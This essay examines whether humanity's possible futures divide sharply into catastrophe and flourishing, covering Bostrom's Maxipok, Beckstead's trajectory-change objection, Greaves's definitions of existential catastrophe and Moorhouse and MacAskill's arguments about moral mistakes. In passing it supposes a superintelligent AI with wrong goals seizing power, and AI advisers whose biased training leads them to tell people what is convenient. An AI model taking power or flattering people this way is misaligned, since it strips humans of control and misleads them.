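# Whether Possible Futures Divide into Catastrophe and Flourishing

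## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

Philosophers who write about the long-term future disagree about how much the futures open to humanity differ in value if it survives. Some hold that possible futures fall into two groups: those worth almost nothing, such as futures in which humanity dies out early, and those worth nearly as much as any future could be, with very little in between. Recent writers call this claim Dichotomy. Its opponents think that a surviving civilisation could end up almost anywhere from worthless to superb, and that many of the likely outcomes are middling.

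The disagreement affects how people can best help the distant future. If nearly all the futures in which humanity survives are about equally good, people can do little except make survival more likely. If those futures differ greatly in value, steering towards the better ones could do as much good as securing survival, or more.

### Why the long-term future carries so much weight

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He held that the step from 99% to 100% was far worse, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old, the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years or so, and a war with no survivors would prevent all the history that could still come.

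The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on Parfit's point in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He calculated that if a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length are still possible. If people also settle other star systems, his lower bound is 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience if future minds run mostly on computers.

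Such numbers affect decisions through expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an action lowers the chance of losing the whole future by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸. If that future would contain 10¹⁶ lives, the expected gain is a hundred million lives. Bostrom's calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives count for twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. The estimates that involve space settlement and digital minds are speculative, but the smallest estimate depends on neither and is still very large.

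Bostrom uses the term "existential catastrophe" for human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper that William MacAskill and Guive Assadi wrote for the research organisation Forethought, gives examples other than extinction. In one, the world enters a stable totalitarian regime and never escapes. In another, a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals takes power and makes a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas. The end of the biological species need not be a catastrophe, because by "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originates on Earth. Descendants who had altered themselves beyond recognition could still carry its potential forward.

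Bostrom's definition sets no exact threshold for a "drastic" loss of humanity's potential. A permanent loss of 99% plainly counts as a catastrophe, and a loss of 1% plainly does not. The vagueness does no harm if hardly any likely future falls between the two.

### Measuring the value of a future

Estimating how many futures fall between catastrophe and flourishing requires a scale of value, but "twice as good" has no obvious meaning when comparing whole civilisations. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define it through gambles in *No Easy Eutopia*. One future is twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and near-term extinction is as good as a guarantee of the second. If extinction has a value of 0, then half the first future's value equals the second's.

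"As good as" refers here to a moral view's ranking of uncertain prospects, whatever a person might want for themselves. For the scale to work, the ranking has to satisfy the standard conditions of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out:

- The view can compare any two prospects.
- If it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
- If it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
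- Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

Some moral views fail these conditions, usually because they hold that some outcomes cannot be compared, and the scale cannot represent those views. It can represent views on which things other than consequences also matter. For example, a person may rank outcomes in this way and still think it wrong to break a promise to bring about the best one.

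The definition does not represent caution about risk separately from value. If a moral view ranks a guaranteed future above a 50–50 gamble out of caution, the scale gives the guaranteed future more than half the value of the gamble's prize.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a test case they call Common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, living wherever they choose in or around the solar system, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can join many different groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise again, and there is very little suffering among animals or non-biological minds.

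You can measure the value you assign to Common-sense utopia by comparing a guarantee of that future with a gamble. The gamble offers some chance of a future about as good as humanity could realistically achieve, and otherwise a painless extinction in the near term. The value is how high that chance must be for the gamble to be as good as the guarantee, in your moral judgement rather than your personal preference.

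Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, based on a well-informed estimate of how likely different futures are. They give it a value of 1. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. The table applies these definitions to four possible answers.

| Chance of a best feasible future that makes the gamble as good as the guarantee | Value of Common-sense utopia | What Common-sense utopia then is |
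|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | Near-best |
| 60% | 0.6 | Mostly great |
| 10% | 0.1 | Far short of mostly great |
| 0.001% | 0.00001 | Hardly better than extinction, on this scale |

Serious moral views give answers across this whole range. MacAskill and Assadi report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is so good that one should give up Common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. That intuition alone only places Common-sense utopia above 0.001. They also think, more strongly, that from a common-sense perspective it has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. On other views, the most value attainable grows in proportion to the resources used, and Common-sense utopia uses the resources of one solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on such views even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future,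 with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guarantee of Common-sense utopia.

A future can score low on this scale and still be wonderful in absolute terms. A future worth 0.1 might contain more happiness than all of history so far, because the number measures only how far it falls short of what humanity could have had. Value doesn't jump at the lines at 0.5 and 0.9, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. A percentile fixes the top of the scale, so people with different forecasts will put the 1 in different places. Someone who thinks large-scale space settlement is practically impossible has a much more modest best feasible future in mind, and so will rate Common-sense utopia higher.

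### Where Maxipok came from

The idea that only two kinds of future matter grew out of a rule for setting priorities. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops beyond its present limits. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation realises only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation develops, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have all but disappeared. So from the start, Bostrom counted some futures with large, technically advanced populations as disasters.

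In the same paper he proposed a rule of thumb, which he called Maxipok, for people who act out of concern for humankind as a whole: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. The 2013 paper has almost the same wording, with "OK" for "okay" and "existential catastrophe" for "existential disaster". In both papers Bostrom says that Maxipok is at best a rule of thumb and is not absolutely valid, because there are other moral goals. The rule is meant to keep scarce altruistic effort away from projects that feel good and achieve little.

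Bostrom contrasted Maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can remove existential risk entirely, so the worst case is always imminent doom, and he joked that someone following maximin would start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Maxipok avoids that result because it focuses on probabilities. It also treats every okay outcome alike, so it gives no reason to prefer a magnificent future to one that barely avoids counting as a catastrophe. As a rule of thumb, this is harmless if okay outcomes are nearly equal in value, but it could sacrifice a great deal of value if they are not.

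Maxipok became influential through an argument in Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". The essay opens with an apparent case for developing technology faster. If the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has 10¹³ stars, and each could support ten billion people, then every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion possible human lives. A utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, might conclude that faster technological progress is the most important cause.

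Bostrom concluded instead that losing the future altogether is much worse than reaching it late, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent lasts years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". This conclusion does not hold on every moral view. Someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, would count extinction as an enormous disaster but would still have to balance safety against the speed at which new technology could help those people.

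According to the online reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who cite the phrase usually mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion into space, whereas Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay. His 2003 argument for Maxipok compares catastrophe with delay and leaves out futures that arrive on time but are somewhat better or worse than they might have been.

### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

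The philosopher Nick Beckstead pointed out that missing option in 2013. He distinguished actions that help people in the near term, speed up development, or change the world's trajectory, meaning the long-run course of its wealth, technology, culture and wellbeing. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme change of trajectory, and there are smaller ones. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so soon afterwards, so his invention mostly sped up development. The US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have been different, and it is now hard to change. Beckstead claimed that values, norms and institutions might also depend on early events for a very long time, sometimes for the worse.

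He then reconstructed Bostrom's argument. Humanity's future influence is, in expectation, astronomically large, so the expected value of the future is too. What matters most is therefore to maximise humanity's long-term potential, and some available actions reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount. From this, defenders of Maxipok infer that which action is best depends primarily on how it affects existential risk. Beckstead accepted the importance of long-term potential but rejected the inference, because avoiding catastrophe is only one way to increase that potential. The same premises support the broader conclusion that what matters most is how an action changes humanity's trajectory in any lasting way.

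If the chance of survival is 90% and surviving futures have an average value of one unit, raising the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point adds 0.001 units of expected value, while making every surviving future 0.2% better adds 0.0018. A larger future multiplies both figures equally, so its size does not favour either action.

Beckstead agreed that preventing extinction is better than making the future a millionth better, and he still thought targeted work on particular risks was promising. But he objected that comparing the size of two problems is little help in finding where effort does the most good, which also depends on how tractable each problem is and how many people already work on it.

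Beckstead had sent Bostrom the argument in advance and printed Bostrom's e-mailed reply beneath the essay. Bostrom began by warning that anyone can make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, but that a principle weakened to "do what is best" guides nobody. He added that many changes of trajectory already count as existential catastrophes, since the concept includes becoming permanently stuck in a radically inferior state.

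Bostrom then made the remark that Forethought quotes and from which the later debate starts. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful to the extent that likely scenarios fall relatively sharply into two categories, "very good ones and very bad ones". If there is instead a wide range of about equally plausible scenarios whose value varies continuously, the concept is less useful and one needs a more complicated calculation. In favour of the two categories, he observed that extinction is "quite dichotomous" and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best track over time.

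This defence is conditional and fairly guarded. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the 2026 paper, describes Dichotomy as an implicit assumption behind Maxipok. In the reply, Bostrom makes it an explicit condition on how useful the concept is, and he does not claim that it holds exactly. He allows, as exceptions, that global values and the ability to coordinate might vary by degrees, and that the value of the long-term outcome might vary with them. He also noted that Maxipok does not favour direct measures such as asteroid defence over indirect ones. Beckstead agreed that the range of possible end states was a key question. He thought the size of the future alone could put reducing existential risk ahead of every other lasting change only if one were highly confident that surviving civilisations converge on something close to the best outcome.

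In the online discussion of the essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the two categories on different grounds. He wrote that maxipok follows partly from practical features of the actual risks, which tend to have thresholds. Killing the last thousand people, he argued, is much worse than killing everyone except a thousand, because only the former ends human history. He also saw advanced AI as a pass-fail test, in which either people build a stable, self-improving AI whose goals rest on what humans would want on reflection, or some event permanently prevents them from doing so. Beckstead agreed that thresholds matter in such scenarios, but replied that other scenarios were plausible too, including decentralised worlds of markets and democracies, where more continuous changes could matter a great deal. For example, he imagined early wealth deciding who receives which resources, so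 that people who would have used them well get a smaller share and the future is some fraction worse than it could have been.

Yudkowsky's argument gives a good reason to expect a sharp lower boundary, since a civilisation either passes such a test or fails it. It is less informative about what lies above the boundary. Two sharp peaks appear only if all civilisations that pass do almost equally well. Showing this requires a further argument, for example that an AI with the right kind of goals would make nearly the best use of whatever it controlled.

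Two recent works reopened the question. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, August 2025) argues that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures is even mostly great, so a civilisation could survive and grow rich yet miss most of what it might have achieved. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, January 2026) turns Bostrom's conditional remark into an exact statement of Dichotomy and argues against both Dichotomy and Maxipok.

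## Dichotomy stated exactly, and when it supports putting survival first

Bostrom told Beckstead that the more sharply the likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones, the more useful the concept of existential risk is. To work out how sharp the division must be, Forethought separates the good an action does by preventing catastrophe from the good it does by improving the futures that avoid catastrophe.

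### Splitting an action's value in two

The comparison starts from a baseline action, b, in which you waste the time or money under your control. For any other action, x, the question is how much better the future becomes in expectation than it would be under b. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and let K be the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of the future is P multiplied by K, and the action changes it from PbKb to PxKx. Subtracting PxKb and adding it back again gives

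ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

where ΔEV is the action's overall impact. Forethought calls (Px − Pb)Kb the existential impact, the part that comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. It calls Px(Kx − Kb) the trajectory impact, the part that comes from changing how good the future is without one.

Suppose an action raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 82%, and raises the average value of a future without catastrophe from 0.50 to 0.51. Expected value rises from 0.40 to 0.4182. Of this gain, 0.01 is existential impact and 0.0082 is trajectory impact. The trajectory impact includes 0.0002 that exists only because both quantities rose together, and that amount could just as well be counted as existential impact.

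Because the formula gives every catastrophe a value of zero, an action that makes a permanent tyranny less cruel, without making it less likely, has neither kind of impact. Someone who thinks that some catastrophes are far worse than extinction would need to add a third term, the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the change in the average value of catastrophes.

### From two peaks to a rule of action

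Bostrom's Maxipok is an instruction, and an instruction can't follow from a claim about how futures are distributed. Forethought therefore replaces it with the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, every action with near-best overall impact also has at least close to near-best existential impact. For example, "near-best" could mean 90% of the greatest possible impact and "close to near-best" could mean 88%. If the claim is true, people looking for the most valuable actions lose almost nothing by searching only among those that do most to prevent catastrophe.

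Dichotomy concerns the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe, so it excludes anything that alien civilisations do independently of us. According to Dichotomy, the distribution of this difference over possible futures is very strongly bimodal, "no matter what actions we take". A significant share of the probability lies in a cluster of low or near-zero value, another significant share in a cluster of high value, and little in between, and no action can move futures outside the two clusters.

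Maxipok follows only with two further assumptions. People must be able to make a meaningful change to the total probability of the low cluster, and differences in value within a cluster must be very small compared with the gap between the clusters. The derivation then runs as follows:

1. Count every future in the low cluster as a catastrophe. Nearly all the other futures then lie in the high cluster.
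2. Since no action can push futures outside the clusters, an action can only move probability from one cluster to the other or move futures around within a cluster.
3. Moving probability between clusters changes P, which is existential impact. Moving futures around within the high cluster changes K, which is trajectory impact.
4. Differences within the high cluster are tiny, so trajectory impact is tiny too, while the gap between the clusters makes existential impact large.
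5. An action that is near-best overall must therefore owe almost all its value to existential impact, so it is close to near-best on that measure as well.

Under the illustrative thresholds, trajectory impact has to be tiny to guarantee Maxipok. Suppose the greatest possible overall impact is 100 units and no available action has a trajectory impact of more than one unit in either direction. An action with an overall impact of 90 then has an existential impact of at least 89. No action can have an existential impact above 101, because its overall impact would then exceed 100. Since 89 is just over 88% of 101, Maxipok holds. If trajectory impact could reach two units, Maxipok would no longer be guaranteed.

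Forethought calls the extra assumptions fairly innocuous and does not challenge them. They look more demanding when people can change the probability of catastrophe only slightly. Suppose the best available action cuts existential risk by one percentage point, and a future without catastrophe is worth 1. The gain is 0.01, so trajectory impact must stay below about 0.0001. A high cluster from 0.95 to 1 is narrow compared with the gap between clusters, but it leaves room for changes 500 times that size. Maxipok would still hold if comparable effort could move futures only a tiny distance within the cluster, but the cluster's narrowness alone doesn't establish that people can achieve so little.

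### Strong World Government

The argument depends on the words "no matter what actions we take" in the definition. Forethought's main example against Maxipok shows why.

In *Strong World Government*, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control over citizens, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

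Suppose the future without a world government has a value of 1 if humanity survives. Its expected value is then 0.99, and forming the government lowers it to 0.95. The existential impact is +0.01, the trajectory impact is −0.05, and the overall impact is −0.04. Someone who follows Maxipok would still form the government, because doing so maximises the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a 5% loss is not drastic enough to be a catastrophe. The example also contradicts the exact version of Maxipok, provided the decision is among those with the highest stakes. Refusing is the best choice, but it has zero existential impact, while forming the government has an existential impact of 0.01.

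Before anyone acts, the futures in this example divide as sharply as possible, with 99% of the probability at 1 and 1% at 0. A forecaster who looked only at what would happen by default would conclude that Dichotomy was true. Following Maxipok would still be a mistake, because one of the available actions puts all the probability at 0.95. Defenders of Dichotomy therefore have to show both that likely futures form two peaks and that nobody could move futures away from those peaks by trying.

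One possible reply is that 0.95 lies inside the high cluster, so the example is consistent with Dichotomy. It still violates the assumption about differences within a cluster, since a 5% difference outweighs a one-point change in risk. Eliminating a risk of extinction is worth a permanent loss of value if the risk is larger than the fraction lost. If bioterrorism carried an 8% risk, forming the government would raise expected value from 0.92 to 0.95. The example doesn't show how often real choices have this form, and it assumes the loss is permanent, which sceptics about lasting influence would dispute.

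Forethought also gives a more general reason to think that actions might produce middling futures. Suppose someone becomes dictator of a global regime that never falls. Depending on the dictator's values, the resulting society could be anywhere from as bad as possible to as good as possible, though the best outcome would require a dictator willing to change the regime. If so, anyone who could influence the dictator's values could move the future to any point in that range. This argument isn't decisive, because survivors might converge on good values, value might have a low upper limit that most of them would come close to, or the best uses of resources might be so much better than the rest that middling outcomes are worth little by comparison.

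### Avoiding catastrophe is more than surviving

Dichotomy, even if true, doesn't determine how many of the futures in which humanity survives belong to the low cluster. Some people who accept it believe that nearly all surviving civilisations do about equally well. Others believe only that there are two clusters, and on their view many survivors could end up in the low one, for instance under a permanent tyranny or in a rich society that creates almost nothing of value. Both beliefs support Maxipok, but only the belief that nearly all survivors do well supports putting survival first.

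The table uses invented numbers to compare the two beliefs. Under both, the chance of extinction is 10%, a future in the high cluster is worth 1, and a future in the low cluster is worth 0.

| | Nearly all survivors do well | Most survivors end near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a surviving civilisation reaches the high cluster | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe, including extinction | 14.5% | 82% |
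| Expected value of the future | 0.855 | 0.18 |
| Gain from removing all risk of extinction | 0.095 | 0.02 |
| Gain from ensuring that every survivor does well | 0.045 | 0.72 |

Every gain in the table comes from moving probability out of the low cluster, so every gain counts as existential impact. Maxipok is therefore sound guidance in both columns. But reading "reduce existential risk" as "prevent extinction" would be a serious mistake in the right-hand column, where removing all risk of extinction achieves less than 3% of the gain available from steering the survivors.

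People often make this substitution. In a forum discussion, MacAskill corrected someone who had equated a 20% existential risk with an 80% chance of survival. Humanity can survive an existential catastrophe, so the chance of survival might be well above 80%. He added that the term conflates two quite different ways of affecting the future.

Bostrom's remark about approaching the best track covered only *sufficiently good* civilisations, so it doesn't commit him to the view that nearly all survivors do well. Forethought interprets him to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value will go on to achieve, say, 90%. A civilisation below that threshold could survive for a billion years and still achieve little of the possible value. Forethought also describes an extreme version, which it finds implausible, on which almost every civilisation that avoids extinction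 ends up as a similar kind of society. If that society were good, survival would be the top priority. On the threshold version, survival is the top priority only if today's civilisation, or nearly any successor it is likely to have, is already above the threshold.

### How much must humanity lose?

Sorting survivors into clusters requires deciding how large a loss must be to count as catastrophic. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Like Bostrom, she counts disasters that stop short of extinction. Her examples include a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level that never regains technological civilisation, and extreme climate change that permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support.

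Greaves takes the value of humanity's future to be the value the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. She comes closest to endorsing a definition of existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of that future's *expected* value. She writes that "a large fraction" might be 90%, "but 50% would also be reasonable", and considers this looseness desirable because the concept is loose.

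Choosing a threshold of 50% or 90% makes almost no difference if Dichotomy is true, because hardly any likely event would destroy a fraction of expected value between the two, but it makes a large difference if Dichotomy is false. Suppose that humanity is sure to survive and that the value of its future is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the expected value is 0.5. With a threshold of 50%, any future below 0.25 counts as a catastrophe, and existential risk is 25%. With a threshold of 90%, only futures below 0.05 count, and existential risk is 5%. Two people who agree on every forecast and every value could then set different priorities under Maxipok because they chose different thresholds.

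Greaves measures the loss against what humanity could expect, while Bostrom writes of a loss of *potential*. She argues that potential can't mean the value of the best future that remains possible. In her example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will almost certainly last until humanity's extinction, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense hasn't fallen, although the takeover is clearly an existential catastrophe. She also rejects measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible, since that would assume that the dictators act well too. She thinks potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value.

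In another of Greaves's test cases, a dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. The rest of humanity keeps hoping for liberation. If people later learn the truth, their expectations collapse, but Greaves thinks the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Under her definition, whether an event is a catastrophe therefore depends on what it would cause, not on what it would reveal about things that have already happened.

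Defining existential catastrophe by lost expected value has an awkward result when great futures are unlikely. If there is a 1% chance of a future worth 1 and a 99% chance of a future worth 0.05, the expected value is 0.0595. An event that ruled out the great future would lower this by only 16%, so it would not be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition, even though humanity would permanently miss 95% of the value it might have had. In Forethought's framework, the future worth 0.05 would fall in the low cluster and count as a catastrophe. Whether following Maxipok means fighting for the unlikely great future thus depends on which definition people adopt.

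Greaves calls the counterpart of an existential catastrophe an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises expected value by an amount comparable to, or greater than, the existing expected value of humanity's future. Securing the great future in the example would multiply expected value about seventeenfold, so it easily qualifies. She observes that when the chance of a great future is neither very low nor very high, the same action tends both to reduce the risk of catastrophe and to raise the chance of a eucatastrophe. The two goals diverge when a mediocre future is already almost certain, because people could then prevent every catastrophe in her sense and still miss most of the attainable value.

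### The case for Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Some defenders of Maxipok argue that it can't be true or false. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his Effective Altruism Forum posts, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt said that Forethought made a type error in calling Maxipok false, because it is a heuristic. Maxipok won't give the right answer every time, so it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules the same people might reasonably have adopted.

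Cotton-Barratt distinguished the heuristic from what he called "strong maxipok", the claim that the rule applies so broadly that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good, impartially considered, should adopt it as a guiding principle. Strong maxipok can be false, and he said he had argued against it himself. He conceded that Bostrom sometimes writes in support of something like it, and that others have invoked the rule in the strong form. The concession is fair, because although Bostrom calls Maxipok at best a rule of thumb, his abstract describes reducing existential risk through the rule as a "strongly action-guiding principle for utilitarian concerns".

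Cotton-Barratt also doubted that believers in Maxipok ever held the exact version. He wrote that even when he was broadly convinced of the rule, he might not have accepted Forethought's formulation, which seemed to him much stronger. The arithmetic above supports this, since the illustrative thresholds allow trajectory impact of only about 1% of the best overall impact, and a rule of thumb could miss far more than that and still be very useful. Before giving up the heuristic, he would want practical guidelines for finding better actions, not just proof that they exist. Forethought suggests some alternatives, such as delaying the division of resources in space, but he thinks it doesn't directly argue that pursuing them would do better in expectation than following Maxipok.

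This reply lowers the standard for Maxipok without showing that the rule meets it. *Strong World Government* is a single invented case, and a good heuristic can fail in a single case. But the claim that a heuristic does better than its rivals also needs support, and counting how often it does better is the wrong measure if its rare failures are very harmful. The comparison has to weigh the size of the errors and how easily people can agree on a rule. Another participant in the forum discussion remarked that rival powers might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

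Cotton-Barratt then offered a weaker form of Dichotomy, which he found much more intuitive. It concerns things humanity could lock in that would have predictable long-term effects on the value of civilisation and move it away from the best outcomes. He suggested that most of these would leave humanity in worlds less than 10% as good as those without the lock-in, so they would count as existential catastrophes themselves. He stressed "most", and accepted as an exception a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. The weaker claim could still be enough to guide many decisions.

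Suppose ten lock-ins are possible, all equally likely and equally easy to prevent. Nine would each destroy 95% of the future's value and one would destroy 30%. The nine drastic ones then account for about 97% of the expected loss, so someone who ignored the mild one would lose little. But if the mild lock-in were thirty times as likely as each drastic one, or thirty times as easy to prevent, it would offer slightly more expected value than all nine drastic ones together. So the weaker Dichotomy supports the heuristic only if mild lock-ins are not much more common or much easier to influence than drastic ones, and Cotton-Barratt's comment includes no argument for that.

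The weaker claim also doesn't support putting survival first, because a lock-in that eliminates 95% of the future's value can happen with everyone alive. Preventing it may require work on institutions, the distribution of power or the values of whoever is in charge. Forethought recommends much the same work. When the lock-ins are drastic, the two sides disagree less about what to do than about whether to call it reducing existential risk.

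Cotton-Barratt had earlier proposed a target to pursue alongside avoiding catastrophe. He reasoned that reaching one of the best futures requires getting many decisions right, which is extremely unlikely to happen by luck. Great futures must therefore come from a process that makes good decisions systematically, and a process that reliable would probably get almost everything right. This is close to Dichotomy, with a cluster of great futures of similar value and few of intermediate value, except where different groups divide up the universe.

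He called the target good reflective governance, meaning a starting point and a way of deliberating good enough that civilisation would eventually reach something great. Like extinction, it would be hard to leave once reached, because people using a good decision-making process would take care to replace it only with one at least as good. He warned against trying to set it up soon, because nobody yet knows what it requires and a flawed version, such as a thoughtful dictatorship that overlooks something of great value, could be just as permanent. For now he favoured spreading truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral seriousness, which make a good process more likely without fixing its form. Under Forethought's formula, success would count mostly as existential impact, because missing the target usually leaves the future in the low cluster. Someone guided only by the phrase "avoid catastrophe"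 might never think of working on it.

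## How a single flaw could cost most of a future's value

Cotton-Barratt's case for good reflective governance starts from the idea that a great future requires many right decisions. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree, and add that a single wrong decision could eliminate most of the future's value even if all the others are right. They first argue that if people today are making grave moral mistakes without knowing it, people in a richer society could do the same.

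### Mistakes a society doesn't know it is making

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams gave two arguments that Western society, and the United States in particular, is probably doing something terribly wrong without realising it. He counts wrongdoing as a moral catastrophe if it is serious and large-scale and many members of society share responsibility for it.

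Williams's inductive argument is that nearly every past society had moral blind spots. Societies oppressed people because of their race, sex, religion or birth, fought needless wars and tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible believed they were acting well. The Romans prided themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume that the present generation is the first to get everything right. He expects the first such generation to have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

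In his disjunctive argument, Williams asks you to imagine that all your favourite political causes have won. Society could still be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms them, how to punish injustice, or what it owes to future people. If you are 95% confident, on each of 15 independent issues, that current practice isn't catastrophic, you should be only about 46% confident (0.95¹⁵) that none of the 15 practices is. Williams considers these figures conservative. The full list is probably longer, and some mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently, which makes it more likely that society is making at least one.

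Often no choice is safe. If a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for decades. If the wrongness of killing depends on how conscious the victim is, and a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a human, then the yearly slaughter of a hundred million American pigs is a disaster of similar size. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter, about a million women a year are disrupting their lives to raise children from accidental pregnancies because their culture wrongly taught them that they should.

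Williams's arguments assume that there are moral facts to be wrong about. They also show less than Moorhouse and MacAskill need. Williams's benchmark is a practice that victimises around a million people a year. About sixty million people die every year, so even if the practice killed all its victims, it would cut short fewer than one life in fifty. People in such a world would be guilty of something dreadful, but the world might still have most of the value open to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore use "moral catastrophe" to mean a sufficiently large loss of value, whether or not many people are to blame.

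Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on many moral views, a single flaw already deprives the world of most of its value. On most religious views, most people follow the wrong faith or none. On a pro-life view, the more than 70 million abortions a year outnumber homicides by over a hundred to one. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, environmentalists to the destruction of ecosystems, and socialists to extreme inequality. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves stress animal farming, and think the misery of tens of billions of animals a year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

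Someone can accept all this and still expect a great future, if growing wealth and knowledge will cure such problems. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe chronic pain, for which doctors have just developed a cure. The person's life is poor now, but a nearly ideal one is within easy reach. They call the most natural version of this optimism "easygoing liberalism", the view that a rich and free society is already mostly great, whatever its members choose to do.

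### Flaws that abundance would not remove

Moorhouse and MacAskill test easygoing liberalism on Common-sense utopia, an imagined future in which a hundred billion free and happy people live in and around the solar system. They look for choices that the description leaves open but that could determine most of that future's value.

**Population size.** On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On critical-level views, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value. Suppose a civilisation can support either ten billion people with wellbeing of 100 each or a trillion people with wellbeing of 2 each. On the total view, the smaller population is worth one trillion and the larger two trillion. With a critical level of 5, the smaller population is worth 950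 billion and the larger is worth minus three trillion.

Common-sense utopia also does badly on the total view because it occupies so little space. A galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a single solar system of them. The utopia's inhabitants would have little reason to notice the loss, because adding people elsewhere would not make their own lives better.

If conscious software becomes common, it will probably far outnumber biological people. Its owners might treat it as they treat software now. The digital beings might be much worse off than they could have been, even if they didn't suffer. On some views, owning a being with moral status is wrong even if the being enjoys its life and wants to do its work. On others, death is bad in itself, so switching off so many of them would be an enormous loss.

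Giving digital beings full rights carries a different risk. A fast-growing digital population with votes would soon hold most of the political power. Someone who thinks human values are distinctively important might see this as the loss of almost everything worthwhile. Society could make either mistake through false beliefs, indifference, or AI advisers whose biased training leads them to tell people what is convenient.

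**The theory of wellbeing.** Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. Today all three theories have similar practical implications, because money, health and education help people on any of these accounts. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this agreement is unsurprising, since philosophers built each theory to fit the same familiar cases. The theories could still differ widely in what they imply about unfamiliar cases.

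A civilisation that can design new kinds of minds might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. An objective-list theorist might think that future had lost almost all its value. If the civilisation chose lives of striving, discovery and friendship instead, a hedonist might think it had wasted vast resources that could have supported far more bliss.

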